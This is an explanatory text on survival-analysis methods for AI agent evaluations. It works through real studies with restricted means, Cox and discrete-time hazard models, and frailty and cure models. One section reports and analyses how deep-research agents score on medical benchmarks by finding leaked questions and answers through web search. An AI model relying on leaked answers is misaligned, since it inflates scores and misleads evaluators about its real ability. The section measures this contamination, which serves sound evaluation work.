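The average number of attempts to success is often impossible to estimate, because some items stay unsolved and might never be solved. The restricted mean replaces every time beyond a stated limit with the limit itself, and then takes the average. With a limit of L, it is:

S(0) + S(1) + … + S(L − 1)

S(k) is the share of items still unsolved after k attempts, so S(0) is 1. An agent makes attempt k + 1 only if the item is unsolved after attempt k, so S(k) is also the share of items that need attempt k + 1. Summing S(k) from k = 0 therefore gives the mean number of attempts per item. If time is measured continuously, the sum becomes the area under the survival curve.

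For the ten items, the restricted mean with a limit of 3 attempts is 1 + 0.70 + 0.60 = 2.30. This is the average number of attempts per item an evaluator should expect to run with a maximum of three. It treats an item solved at attempt 3 the same as one still unsolved. A limit of 4 separates them by counting the unsolved item as 4, and gives 2.30 + 0.45 = 2.75. We can calculate this without observing a fourth attempt, because any item unsolved after three needs at least four. Both figures are correct, so a restricted mean should always be reported with its limit.

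A low restricted mean is good when the event is success, but *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* uses it for the number of steps before an agent fails, where higher is better.

### Memory against plain retries

Bai and colleagues tested an agent with several kinds of memory. The agent had up to six attempts at each item and stopped at its first success. With one method, Reflexion, it wrote a note after each failure about what went wrong and read its notes before later attempts. In the control, which most studies of learning agents need, the same agent tried again without notes. Both conditions shared the same recorded first attempt, so their results could differ only from attempt 2 onwards.

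One experiment used GPT-4o mini on 134 household tasks from AlfWorld, a simulated home that the agent explores through text. The published percentages convert to whole numbers of tasks; for example, 68.7% is 92 tasks.

| Attempt | Newly solved, notes | Newly solved, retry | Total solved, notes | Total solved, retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 76 | 76 (56.7%) | 76 (56.7%) |
| 2 | 16 | 10 | 92 (68.7%) | 86 (64.2%) |
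| 3 | 10 | 4 | 102 (76.1%) | 90 (67.2%) |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 102 (76.1%) | 95 (70.9%) |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 102 (76.1%) | 96 (71.6%) |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 102 (76.1%) | 100 (74.6%) |

The success rate rose from 56.7% to 76.1%, but plain retries raised it almost as much, to 74.6%. Without this control, the rise would look like a large benefit of learning from failure.

The notes seem to have helped agents succeed sooner. With unsolved tasks counted as 7 attempts, the restricted mean was 2.70 attempts with notes and 2.95 with plain retries. Counting unsolved tasks as 6 gives the average number of attempts the agents actually made, which was 2.46 with notes and 2.69 with plain retries. Either way, the difference is about a quarter of an attempt per task.

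The evidence for a lasting advantage is very weak. After six attempts, 15 tasks were solved only with notes and 13 only with plain retries. The difference of two tasks is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −6 to 9.

The lead of 12 tasks at attempt 3 is more impressive, but we can't tell from the published totals whether it was due to chance. An exact paired test would give p = 0.0005 if the notes agent had solved every task that the retry agent had, and p = 0.08 if the two had recovered entirely different tasks after the first attempt. The gap was also largest at attempt 3, so choosing that attempt after seeing the curves exaggerates the evidence. A test planned in advance could use the restricted mean, which takes the whole curve into account.

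The notes agent solved nothing after attempt 3. The 32 remaining tasks were probably harder than average, but the retry agent solved 13 of them. The notes agent wasn't just repeating itself, either. In versions of the experiment that showed the notes only some of the time, agents exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in 11% of attempts with notes and 38% without. Bai and colleagues suggest that a note can keep the agent focused on a wrong explanation of its failure.

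Their results with occasional notes fit this idea. When the agent saw its notes before only three quarters of its later attempts on average, it solved 81.3% of the tasks. Its cumulative success rate, averaged over the six attempts, was 7.1 points higher than with plain retries (95% interval 0.9 to 13.3, adjusted for the number of schedules compared). This is equivalent to 0.43 fewer attempts per task with a limit of seven attempts. However, the final success rate was not significantly higher.

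The main study covered three newer models on MiniWoB and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Reflexion solved more items than plain retries in four of the six combinations and fewer in the other two. For GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, it raised success from 39% to 55% (interval for the difference 8 to 25 points). For GLM-4.7-FlashX, success fell from 50% to 46%, although this could be chance. Of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 157 failed first attempts on MiniWoB, Reflexion later recovered 86 and plain retries recovered 76, so most of the apparent learning did not require memory.

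It also matters here whether time is counted in attempts or tokens. On WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano used an average of 78,506 tokens per item with Reflexion and 21,703 with plain retries. The comparison is fair if attempts are limited, for example because each one uses up a real opportunity. If tokens are limited instead, the plain-retry control should have been allowed more attempts, and Reflexion's 16-point advantage might shrink.

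A method can have a lower restricted mean without solving the same items faster. Bai and colleagues also tested their own method, VEX², which asks a language model to divide the remaining attempts between different strategies. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on WebShop, it reduced the restricted mean by 0.65 attempts compared with plain retries. VEX² solved more items, and items that only one of the two methods solved accounted for 0.64 of the reduction. Faster success on items that both solved accounted for only 0.01. Publishing the whole curve alongside the restricted mean makes this easier to see.

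### Entering the limit as a success time

Older studies often gave unsolved runs a made-up success time and compared ordinary averages. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to train agents to solve puzzles in small grid worlds. They ran each agent ten times per puzzle. The time to success was the number of frames, or time steps, until the average reward over the last eight episodes first reached 1. If an agent never reached that average, they recorded its time as ten million frames. They then compared agents using one-sided t-tests.

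In a puzzle that required finding a key and opening a door, an agent with an extra reward for novelty took 1.2 million frames on average. The baseline agent took 2.8 million, but that average included one run that never succeeded. The other nine baseline runs must have averaged about 2.0 million. If Massari and colleagues had entered 5 million for the unsolved run, the baseline average would have been 2.3 million, and with 20 million it would have been 3.8 million.

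Choosing a larger number for the unsolved run can weaken the t-test's evidence that the baseline is slower. The larger number raises the baseline's average, but it also increases the spread. As the number grows, the t statistic approaches 1, which is far from significant, however consistent the other nine runs are.

With ten million frames, the comparison gave p = 0.067. After Massari and colleagues removed the third run of every agent, which included the baseline's only failure, it gave p = 0.021. But the failure was part of the baseline's performance, and removing it limits the test to the baseline's successful runs. They also chose the direction of their tests after looking at the training curves, and a one-sided test in the direction the data already favour gives half the two-sided p-value.

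Entering the limit as the time for an unsolved run can be valid, because the restricted mean does the same arithmetic. But the restricted mean uses a limit that every unsolved run reached, and it is reported as an average up to that limit rather than as the average time to success. With only ten runs per agent, a rank-based permutation test would be safer than a t-test. If the unsolved run trained for longer than the slowest success took, it ranks last, and the result doesn't depend on an invented time.

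## Comparing speed of success with Cox and discrete-time hazard models

The log-rank test compares how soon runs succeed under two conditions, without assigning success times to unsolved runs. At each attempt, it pools the successes from both conditions and calculates how many would be expected in each condition if the successes fell at random among the runs still unsolved. It then adds up the differences between the observed and expected numbers over all attempts.

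The AlfWorld experiment by Bai and colleagues, in which an agent retried household tasks with or without notes on its failures, gives five attempts to compare. The shared first attempt left 58 tasks unsolved:

| Attempt | Solved with notes | Solved with plain retries | Expected with notes | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 of 58 (28%) | 10 of 58 (17%) | 13.0 | +3.0 |
| 3 | 10 of 42 (24%) | 4 of 48 (8%) | 6.5 | +3.5 |
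| 4 | 0 of 32 (0%) | 5 of 44 (11%) | 2.1 | −2.1 |
| 5 | 0 of 32 (0%) | 1 of 39 (3%) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0 of 32 (0%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| Total | 26 | 24 | 23.9 | +2.1 |

At attempt 3, for example, 42 of the 90 unsolved runs had notes, so notes should account for 42/90 of the 14 successes, or 6.5. If n runs are unsolved, n₁ with notes and n₂ without, and d of them succeed, the variance of the number that succeed with notes is:

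d × (n₁/n) × (n₂/n) × (n − d)/(n − 1)

The five variances add up to 10.4, so the test statistic is 2.08²/10.4 = 0.42, which gives p = 0.52. The test detects no difference because it uses only the total, in which the early gains and later losses nearly cancel.

This calculation treats the two conditions as independent although they share the same tasks, but this has little effect here. If success with notes were unrelated to success with plain retries, we would expect about 26 × 24/58 = 10.8 of the 58 tasks to be solved eventually under both conditions, and 11 were.

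### The Cox model

The log-rank test gives a p-value but not the size of the effect. The Cox model estimates the size and allows several predictors:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here x is 0 for one condition and 1 for the other, and h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, which can have any shape. In continuous time, a hazard is a rate of success per unit of time rather than a probability. The model assumes that the hazard ratio, e^β, is the same at all times.

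Cox's method estimates β without estimating the baseline. Baer (2026) explains in *Semiparametric efficient estimation of the Cox regression coefficient* that, for each success, the method takes the probability that this run was the one to succeed out of all the runs that could have succeeded at that moment. It then multiplies these probabilities, and the product is called the partial likelihood.

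Suppose model A succeeds after 30,000 and 70,000 tokens, and a third run stops unsolved at 90,000. Model B succeeds after 20,000 and 40,000 tokens, and its third run stops unsolved at 50,000. When B succeeds at 40,000 tokens, two runs of each model are still going. Writing θ for the hazard ratio, each A run has hazard h₀ and each B run has θh₀, so the probability that this particular B run succeeds is:

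θh₀/(2h₀ + 2θh₀) = θ/(2 + 2θ)

The baseline cancels. The partial likelihood for all four successes, in order, is:

θ/(3 + 3θ) × 1/(3 + 2θ) × θ/(2 + 2θ) × 1/2

It is largest at θ = 2.3, the estimated hazard ratio. The last term doesn't depend on θ because only A runs remained. The estimate depends only on the order of the events, so it would be the same if every run had used twice as many tokens.

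Without ties, the log-rank test is the Cox model's score test, which checks whether the partial likelihood peaks at θ = 1. The R output in *Linear Model and Extensions* therefore labels it "Score (logrank) test".

### Why attempt counts cause ties

The partial likelihood assumes that successes happen one at a time. That is reasonable for tokens, but 26 AlfWorld runs succeeded at attempt 2.

To see how the standard methods handle ties, suppose three A runs and two B runs are unsolved, θ is 2, and one run of each model succeeds at the same attempt. The total hazard is 3 + 2 × 2 = 7 times the baseline. The probability that the A run succeeds first and the B run second is 1/7 × 2/6 = 0.048, and the probability of the reverse order is 2/7 × 1/5 = 0.057. The average of the two is 0.052.

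Breslow's method uses the full total both times, which gives 1/7 × 2/7 = 0.041. *FastCPH* (2022) points out that this makes the denominator too big, because the group at risk shrinks after each success. Efron's method subtracts half of the tied runs' combined hazard from the second total, which gives 1/7 × 2/5.5 = 0.052. Efron's method is the default in R's survival package, according to Baer.

Efron's method assumes that tied successes happened in an order nobody recorded, but successes on the same attempt number have no such order. For discrete times, Cox proposed a model in which the condition multiplies the odds of success instead of the hazard. A discrete hazard is a probability, so multiplying it by a constant ratio could push it above 1.

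The exact likelihood for this model compares the runs that succeeded with every other set of the same size. At attempt 2, there are more than 10²⁵ ways to choose 26 runs from 116, but Baer describes a recursion from 1972 that needs only on the order of 26 × 90 = 2,340 steps.

With this many ties, the methods give noticeably different answers. For attempt 2 alone, the estimates are:

| Method | Notes compared with plain retries | Ratio of |
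|---|---|---|
| Breslow | 1.6 | success probabilities |
| Efron | 1.7 | continuous-time hazards, approximately |
| Exact | 1.8 | odds |

### One row per attempt

Logistic regression fits the same discrete-time model more simply:

log(h_k/(1 − h_k)) = α_k + βx

Here h_k is the hazard at attempt k, and each attempt has its own intercept α_k. The data need one row for each attempt in a run, up to and including the first success. A run solved at attempt 3 contributes three rows with outcomes 0, 0 and 1. A run that stopped unsolved after two attempts contributes two rows, both 0.

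The 116 AlfWorld runs become 423 rows. The estimated odds ratio for notes is 1.22 (95% interval 0.66 to 2.25, p = 0.52), consistent with the log-rank test. Separate intercepts also solve the earlier problem with pooling attempts, which made the success rate depend on the attempt limit.

*Uncovering trends in training progression for a national cohort of psychiatry trainees* cites a recommendation to use discrete-time models when there are few time points, long intervals, many participants and little censoring. Most evaluations with a handful of attempts meet the first two conditions. When time is measured in tokens or seconds, a Cox model is usually easier, because a discrete-time model would need a very large table, with one row per unit of time, unless time is grouped into intervals.

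Rows from the same run look like repeated measurements, but they need no correction for correlation. The probability that a run fails twice and then succeeds is:

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × h₃

Logistic regression calculates this product for three independent outcomes of 0, 0 and 1. *Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis* explains that the likelihood always factorises this way because each hazard is conditional on the earlier failures.

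### Several runs of one item

The factorisation doesn't extend to separate runs of the same item, which are still correlated. If the AlfWorld data contained ten identical copies of every run, treating the copies as independent would lower the p-value from 0.52 to 0.04.

The simplest solution is to keep the regression and cluster the standard errors by item. This is a logistic GEE with one row per attempt. The working correlation should be independence, because the number of rows in a cluster depends on how soon its runs succeed. The code below starts from a table with one row per run, where "attempt" is the last attempt made:

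```python
import statsmodels.api as sm
import statsmodels.formula.api as smf

runs = runs.reset_index(drop=True)
rows = runs.loc[runs.index.repeat(runs.attempt)].copy()
rows["k"] = rows.groupby(level=0).cumcount() + 1
rows["success"] = ((rows.k == rows.attempt) & (rows.solved == 1)).astype(int)

fit = smf.gee("success ~ C(k) + condition", "item", rows,
              family=sm.families.Binomial(),
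              cov_struct=sm.cov_struct.Independence()).fit()
```

If the conditions share their first attempt, the evaluator should drop the rows with k = 1 before fitting.

Cox software can make the same correction, but only if the user specifies the clusters. *Linear Model and Extensions* analyses 394 eyes from patients who had one eye treated and the other left as a control. Requesting robust standard errors in R without specifying the patient as the cluster changed the standard error only from 0.169 to 0.170, because R still treated the eyes as independent. Even with clusters specified, the likelihood-ratio and ordinary score tests in the output assume independence, so only the Wald and robust score tests account for the clustering.

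Having few clusters causes the same problems as in an ordinary GEE. Wang, Turner and Li (2022), in *Improving sandwich variance estimation for marginal Cox analysis of cluster randomized trials*, developed nine small-sample corrections for the Cox model and found that the best one depends on the design. When they reanalysed a real trial, the correction changed the conclusion about whether the treatment worked.

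Clustered standard errors leave the estimate as an average over items. Two other approaches estimate an item-specific effect instead:

- **Item strata** give every item its own baseline hazard, so the model compares only runs of the same item. This needs no assumption about how difficulty varies, but items on which no run succeeds contribute nothing.
- **Shared frailty** multiplies the hazard of all runs of an item by the same unobserved number, usually drawn from a gamma distribution with mean 1. It uses more of the data than strata but depends on the assumed distribution.

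Stratifying by task can discard a lot of information, as AlfWorld shows. With one run per condition on each task, the stratified hazard ratio is the number of tasks solved first with notes divided by the number solved first with plain retries. Fifteen tasks were solved only with notes and 13 only with plain retries. The ratio could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 2, depending on which condition led to success first on the 11 tasks solved under both.

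*Shared Frailty Methods for Complex Survival Data* (Gorfine and Zucker, 2022) reviews frailty models for many kinds of clustered data. The discrete-time equivalent of a frailty is a random intercept for each item. *Comparing multilevel and Bayesian spatial random effects survival models* reports that several studies found that discrete-time models with random intercepts and multilevel Cox models gave comparable estimates. As with mixed models for pass rates, an evaluator who wants a population average must average the predictions over the frailty, as *Estimands and doubly robust estimation for cluster-randomized trials with survival outcomes* (2025) does.

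Clustered standard errors are the best default for an overall comparison of conditions. Strata work well when each item has several runs in each condition, and frailty is more useful when each item has only a few runs.

### Checking proportional hazards

In AlfWorld, notes roughly doubled the odds of success at attempts 2 and 3, but the agent with notes solved no more tasks after that. The odds ratio of 1.22 describes these results badly because it implies that notes raised the odds by 22% at every attempt.

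Schoenfeld residuals are the usual check for a Cox model. For each success, the residual is the predictor's value for the successful run minus its expected value among all runs at risk. If hazards are proportional, the residuals show no trend over time. With a single yes/no predictor, the residuals' sums at each attempt are close to the last column of the log-rank table, which changes from positive to negative after attempt 3.

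In the discrete-time setting, the evaluator can compare a model with a single odds ratio for all attempts to one with a separate odds ratio for each attempt. For AlfWorld, a likelihood-ratio test gives p = 0.002 and a Pearson test gives p = 0.009. Both p-values are rough because the counts are small.

An exact calculation supports this. If notes made no difference from attempt 4 onwards, there would be only a 0.3% chance that all ten later successes came from plain retries. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the split at attempt 4 was chosen after seeing the results. It also doesn't prove that the notes became harmful, because the tasks still unsolved by then may have been harder in one condition than in the other.

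Chen warns that hazards are often not proportional in practice, so a planned analysis should include an alternative.

We can let the effect change over time. For attempts 2 and 3, the odds ratio is 2.3 (95% interval 1.1 to 4.7). For attempts 4 to 6, the notes agent had no successes in 96 attempts, so separation rules out a finite estimate. Pooling those attempts and applying Firth's penalty gives an odds ratio of about 0.06.

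A difference in restricted means doesn't require proportional hazards. On the 58 open tasks, with unsolved tasks counted as 7 attempts, notes saved an average of 0.57 attempts (95% interval −0.2 to 1.4, p = 0.16). The p-value is lower than the log-rank test's because the restricted mean counts every attempt saved, which gives early successes more weight.

Accelerated failure time (AFT) models assume that a condition stretches or shrinks the time to success by a constant factor:

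log T = μ + βx + σε

Here T is the time to success, ε is random noise, σ sets its spread, and e^β is the acceleration factor. A factor of 0.5 would halve every percentile of the time to success, including the median. In AlfWorld, the notes agent had solved 76% of all tasks by attempt 3, about as many as plain retries had by attempt 6, which suggests a factor near 0.5. But the notes agent then solved no more tasks, which a constant factor could explain only if plain retries would also have solved none between attempts 7 and 12.

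### Leaked answers in web search

In AlfWorld, the effect of a fixed condition changes over time, while in other studies the predictor changes during a run. *Using Time Dependent Covariates and Time Dependent Coefficients in the Cox Model* (Therneau, Crowson and Atkinson, 2026) describes how to handle both cases in R. In a discrete-time model, a changing predictor is a column whose value can differ between the rows of a run.

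In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used changing predictors to study agents that come across test questions and answers online. Their main agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered questions from six medical benchmarks. Time was measured in turns, and the event was a correct answer. Three predictors switched from 0 to 1 when, respectively, a search returned a link to a site likely to hold benchmark material, a page contained the question, and a page contained the question with its answer.

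The table gives the hazard ratios from their Cox model. The last column multiplies the two ratios:

| Benchmark | Turns with a leaked answer | Ratio for leaked answer (95% interval) | Ratio for benchmark link | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 39 | 4.21 (2.89 to 6.13) | 0.68 | 2.9 |
| MMLU, medical | 56 | 2.21 (1.54 to 3.18) | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| MedMCQA | 769 | 2.27 (2.03 to 2.53) | 0.62 | 1.4 |
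| MedXpertQA | 25 | 2.49 (1.53 to 4.05) | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical | 5 | 8.92 (2.46 to 32.35) | 1.06 | 9.5 |
| Medbullets | 10 | 2.20 (0.99 to 4.86) | 0.78 | 1.7 |

The ratio of 8.92 looks dramatic but rests on five turns in three questions, too few for a reliable interval.

These ratios don't measure how much a leak helps. Wang and colleagues treat a benchmark link as a precondition for a leaked answer, because the agent has to find a page before opening it. The "both" column therefore compares runs that found an answer with runs that had no leak. On MMLU, the two groups had the same hazard, even though finding the answer clearly helped. The agent's accuracy rose from 18% at the turn of the leak to 82% at the next turn.

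The likely explanation is that agents search more when a question is hard for them, and so find more benchmark pages, which pushes the ratios down. The opposite bias is also possible, because an agent that has nearly worked out the answer may search for the exact words that lead to the page.

There is still strong evidence that seeing leaked answers causes agents to answer correctly. Accuracy jumped immediately after the leak within the same runs, rising from 8% to 90% on MedQA. Some of the rise may come from agents giving an answer for the first time, because Wang and colleagues counted turns without an answer as wrong. To measure the size of the effect, an evaluator could restart runs from just before the leak and randomly block the page in half of them.

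### Giving in over 20 steps

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* applies the discrete-time model to a version of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of the 20 steps, an agent could claim a small reward or wait for a larger one. Eight models each faced 64 combinations of conditions, across 84,540 runs in total. The agent claimed early in 14,025 runs (16.6%). The restricted mean was 16.5 steps.

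Telling an agent to act as a child multiplied the odds of claiming at each step by 8.65 compared with an adult persona, and a senior persona multiplied them by 5.60. Requiring the agent to question itself before deciding raised the odds only slightly (odds ratio 1.10, p < 0.001). Whether agents could see what others did made no clear difference (odds ratio 0.99, p = 0.51).

Each odds ratio is an average over all steps and models, but the shape of the hazard differed between models. It was low and nearly flat in some, peaked in the first few steps in others, and rose again after step 14 in a third group. In some models, the child persona mainly enlarged the early peak, so a constant odds ratio of 8.65 probably understates its effect in the early steps and overstates it later.

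The study reports no adjustment for clustering, although agents in the social conditions could see one another's choices, so one agent's claim could influence several runs. The persona effects are large enough that the missing adjustment hardly matters. The effect of 1.10 is less secure and, judging by the published figures, would no longer be statistically significant if clustering multiplied the variance by about ten. Each combination of model and conditions had about 165 runs, so a correlation of 0.06 between runs in the same combination would be enough to increase the variance that much.

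*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses the same task and also fits a hazard model to the fixed conditions. The number of peers seen claiming appears only in its graphs. Adding that number to the regression as a time-varying predictor would test social influence more directly.

### Time until the first wrong answer

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) analysed 36,951 turns from conversations in which nine models first answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight challenges, such as "Are you sure?". The event was the first wrong answer. The main predictors measured drift, or how much the content of the prompts changed during the conversation.

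Schoenfeld tests gave evidence against proportional hazards for drift between consecutive prompts (p = 0.032 in the basic Cox model and 0.021 in a larger one). The evidence was stronger for differences in the effect of drift between AI models (p = 0.003). The tests for cumulative drift were not significant (p = 0.156 and 0.089). With so many turns, even a small departure from proportional hazards can be significant, so the p-values don't measure how badly a single hazard ratio fits.

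Li and colleagues clustered the standard errors by conversation. Clustering by question would have been better, because all nine models answered the same 700 questions and the standard errors need to be corrected for conversations that share a question. They need no correction for turns within one conversation if the hazard model is right.

Li and colleagues then compared how well different models predicted failures in new conversations. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. Averaged over eight rounds, it was 0.344 for the basic Cox model and 0.180 for a Weibull AFT model. They suggest that AFT models did better because they don't assume proportional hazards.

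Relaxing the proportional hazards assumption can't explain the Weibull model's advantage. The Weibull hazard is (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1), where k is the shape and λ is the time scale. Multiplying λ by c multiplies the hazard by c^(−k) at every t, so a Weibull AFT model with fixed predictors is also a proportional hazards model. The log-normal and log-logistic models do relax the assumption, but they scored no better, at 0.180 and 0.187.

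The scores also look doubtful. In round 8, the log-normal model had a Brier score of 0.000, which would require near-certain, correct predictions for every conversation. Yet 52 of the 140 test conversations used to evaluate a warning system never failed. If the scoring left out conversations that had not failed by round 8, a model could get a perfect score by predicting that every conversation would fail by then.

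The finding that cumulative drift protects against errors needs similar caution. The AFT models used one summary of drift per conversation, and longer conversations have more time to accumulate drift. Lasting longer could therefore explain part of the apparent protection. This problem is avoided by a predictor measured at each turn using only what had happened by then.

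## Why a pooled curve can mislead when items differ in difficulty

At each attempt, a Kaplan-Meier curve or a simple hazard model pools all the items that are still unsolved. Easy items tend to leave this pool first, so the remaining items get harder on average. The pooled hazard can therefore fall even if the agent's chance of success on each item never changes.

Suppose an agent attempts 800 items. On half of them it has a 50% chance of success at every attempt, and it never solves the other half.

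| Attempt | Solvable items left | All items left | Solved | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 800 | 200 | 25% |
| 2 | 200 | 600 | 100 | 17% |
| 3 | 100 | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 4 | 50 | 450 | 25 | 6% |

Only the mix of items has changed, but someone who saw just the last column might conclude that the agent performs worse the longer it works, or that its earlier failures interfere with later attempts.

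The plain retries in the AlfWorld experiment are a real example. The agent kept no notes between attempts, so its chance of success on a given household task should have stayed the same. Yet the pooled hazard was 57% at the first attempt, 17% at the second, and 8% on average over the next four.

A flat hazard can hide learning in the same way. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and the agent learns from each failure, so that over three attempts its chance of success rises from 50% to 60% to 70% on easy items and from 10% to 13% to 20% on hard ones. The pooled hazard stays at about 30% because easy items are solved sooner, leaving a larger share of hard items at each attempt, and this offsets the improvement. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of oil exploration. Finding a given amount of oil took more and more drilling over the previous century,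 but geologists could still have been getting better at it if they had found the large, easy fields first.

Selection also distorts comparisons between conditions. Suppose a better agent has a 75% chance on each solvable item in the table, but still never solves the other half. Its pooled hazards are 38%, 15% and 4% on the first three attempts. From the second attempt on, it looks worse than the original agent, although it is better on every solvable item at every attempt. Vaupel and Yashin describe the same pattern in death rates, where a disadvantaged population can appear healthier at old ages because its frailest members have already died.

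### Frailty models

Frailty models, which multiply each item's hazard by an unobserved number, describe this selection effect:

hazard of item i at time t = Z_i × h₀(t)

Here Z_i is the item's frailty, which averages 1 across items at the start, and h₀(t) is the baseline hazard. The term "frailty" comes from studies of mortality, where frail people die sooner. Here the event is success, so a high frailty means an easy item. The pooled hazard is h₀(t) times the average frailty of the items still unsolved, and that average falls as the easy items are solved.

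If the frailties follow a gamma distribution with variance v, the pooled hazard is h₀(t)/(1 + vH₀(t)), where H₀(t) is the baseline hazard added up from 0 to t. With v = 1 and a constant baseline hazard of 1 per hour, the pooled hazard is 1/(1 + t). It halves in the first hour, although no item's hazard changes. The share of items still unsolved is also 1/(1 + t).

A set of identical items, each with a hazard that really falls as 1/(1 + t), would produce exactly the same curve as the items that differ in difficulty. With one run per item, no amount of data could distinguish the two explanations. Predictors such as the model or prompt help only if their effects on the hazard are exactly proportional. Putter and Andersen (2026) point out in *No cure for cure models* that frailty and certain departures from proportional hazards look the same in the data.

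Running each item a second time can distinguish identical items from items that differ in difficulty. If the items are identical, the chance that both runs are still unsolved after an hour is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the items differ and have constant hazards, it is 1/3, because an item unsolved in one run is probably hard and will probably be unsolved in the other.

With several runs per item, a discrete-time model with random item intercepts can separate changes in the hazard of success from differences in item difficulty. Its attempt intercepts estimate how the hazard changes from one attempt to the next on a given item, rather than across the shrinking pool of runs that haven't yet succeeded. The model usually assumes that difficulty is normally distributed, which fits badly if the agent has no chance of solving some items.

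### Items that are never solved

Cure models add a group that never experiences the event. Medical researchers developed them for patients who never relapse, so in an evaluation the "cured" items are, confusingly, the ones the agent never solves. If c is the never-solved share and S_u(t) is the share of solvable items still unsolved at time t, the overall unsolved share is:

S(t) = c + (1 − c) × S_u(t)

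In the 800-item example, this is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^k after k attempts. Putter and Andersen describe the model as a frailty model in which the frailty is either 0 or 1.

The never-solved share is the level at which the curve stops falling, so the evaluator can estimate it only after the curve has levelled off. The table compares two sets of items. In one, half the items are never solved. In the other, the chance of success per attempt varies continuously between items (a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 1.5), and the agent would eventually solve every item.

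| Attempts made | Unsolved, if half are never solved | Unsolved, if all are eventually solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| 4 | 53.1% | 49.2% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 33.6% |

After two attempts the curves are identical, so a cure model fitted to these data could estimate a never-solved share of 50% when the true share is zero. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition that observation must last long enough for the event to occur in every item that can have it. Otherwise an unsolved item could be one that will never be solved or one that has not been solved yet.

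That condition is almost never strictly met. Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow-Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, therefore propose a practical version, in which at most a small share of the susceptible group, such as 1%, has not yet had the event. Reaching 1% takes seven attempts if each has a 50% chance of success, but 44 if each has a 10% chance, which is far more than most evaluations allow. Yuen and Musta warn that stopping too early overstates the share that will never have the event, and that judging a plateau by eye is unreliable.

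Mudunkotuwa and colleagues recommend several checks, one of which is that the ratio of the estimated S_u to the estimated S be below 0.05 at the end of observation. In the 800-item example, the ratio is 0.12 after four attempts and 0.03 after six. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) instead compares the end of the Kaplan-Meier curve with the plateau that the fitted cure model predicts. After two attempts the curve would be at 62.5% and the predicted plateau at 50%, a clear sign that observation ended too soon. Both checks rely on the fitted model, so they can fail if its assumptions about the solvable items are wrong.

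Even a visible plateau can be temporary. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 people who would all eventually have the event, but whose hazard rose and fell in waves. When observation ended during a lull, the survival curve levelled off, standard tests indicated both a plateau and sufficient follow-up, and a cure model estimated that about 55% would never have the event. When observation continued to the next lull, the estimate fell to 25%. Putter and Andersen accept that the example looks contrived, but an agent that changes its strategy after a fixed number of failures could produce a similar curve.

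The AlfWorld results have this kind of plateau. The agent with notes solved no more tasks after attempt 3, but plain retries solved 13 of the 32 tasks it left unsolved, so the plateau doesn't mean those tasks were impossible for the underlying model. It is safer to describe the 32 tasks as "unsolved after six attempts with notes" than as "unsolvable".

### Do agents fail less often as a task goes on?

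The same selection effect is central to a debate about METR's time horizons. Here, time is how long a task takes a human and the event is failure by the agent, so the "survival" curve is the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord proposed a constant hazard, which would follow if a long task were a chain of steps with the same chance of a fatal error at each. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate. The 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

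In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The Weibull shape parameter is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this as evidence against a constant hazard and concluded that agents' hazards "systematically decline as the task goes on".

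The choice of curve matters most when estimating horizons at high success rates. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of 1.7 minutes, while a Weibull curve with shape 0.6 implies about six seconds. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull's, so nobody really knows what the 99% horizons are.

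If some tasks are easier per minute than others, averaging them produces a falling hazard even when each task has a constant one, so a falling pooled hazard doesn't show that the hazard falls *within* a task. Ord warned of this in a footnote to his original paper. Tasks of similar length do differ a great deal in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

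Zhao proved in November 2026 that a curve based on single runs cannot settle the matter. The proof uses a frailty model in which the chance of success on a task of length t is:

p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

Here Z is the task's frailty (higher for harder tasks), s sets the time scale, and k is the shape of the hazard within a task. Zhao showed that a pooled Weibull curve with shape 0.6 could come from any k of 0.6 or more, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, the pooled Weibull fit had a shape of 0.53.

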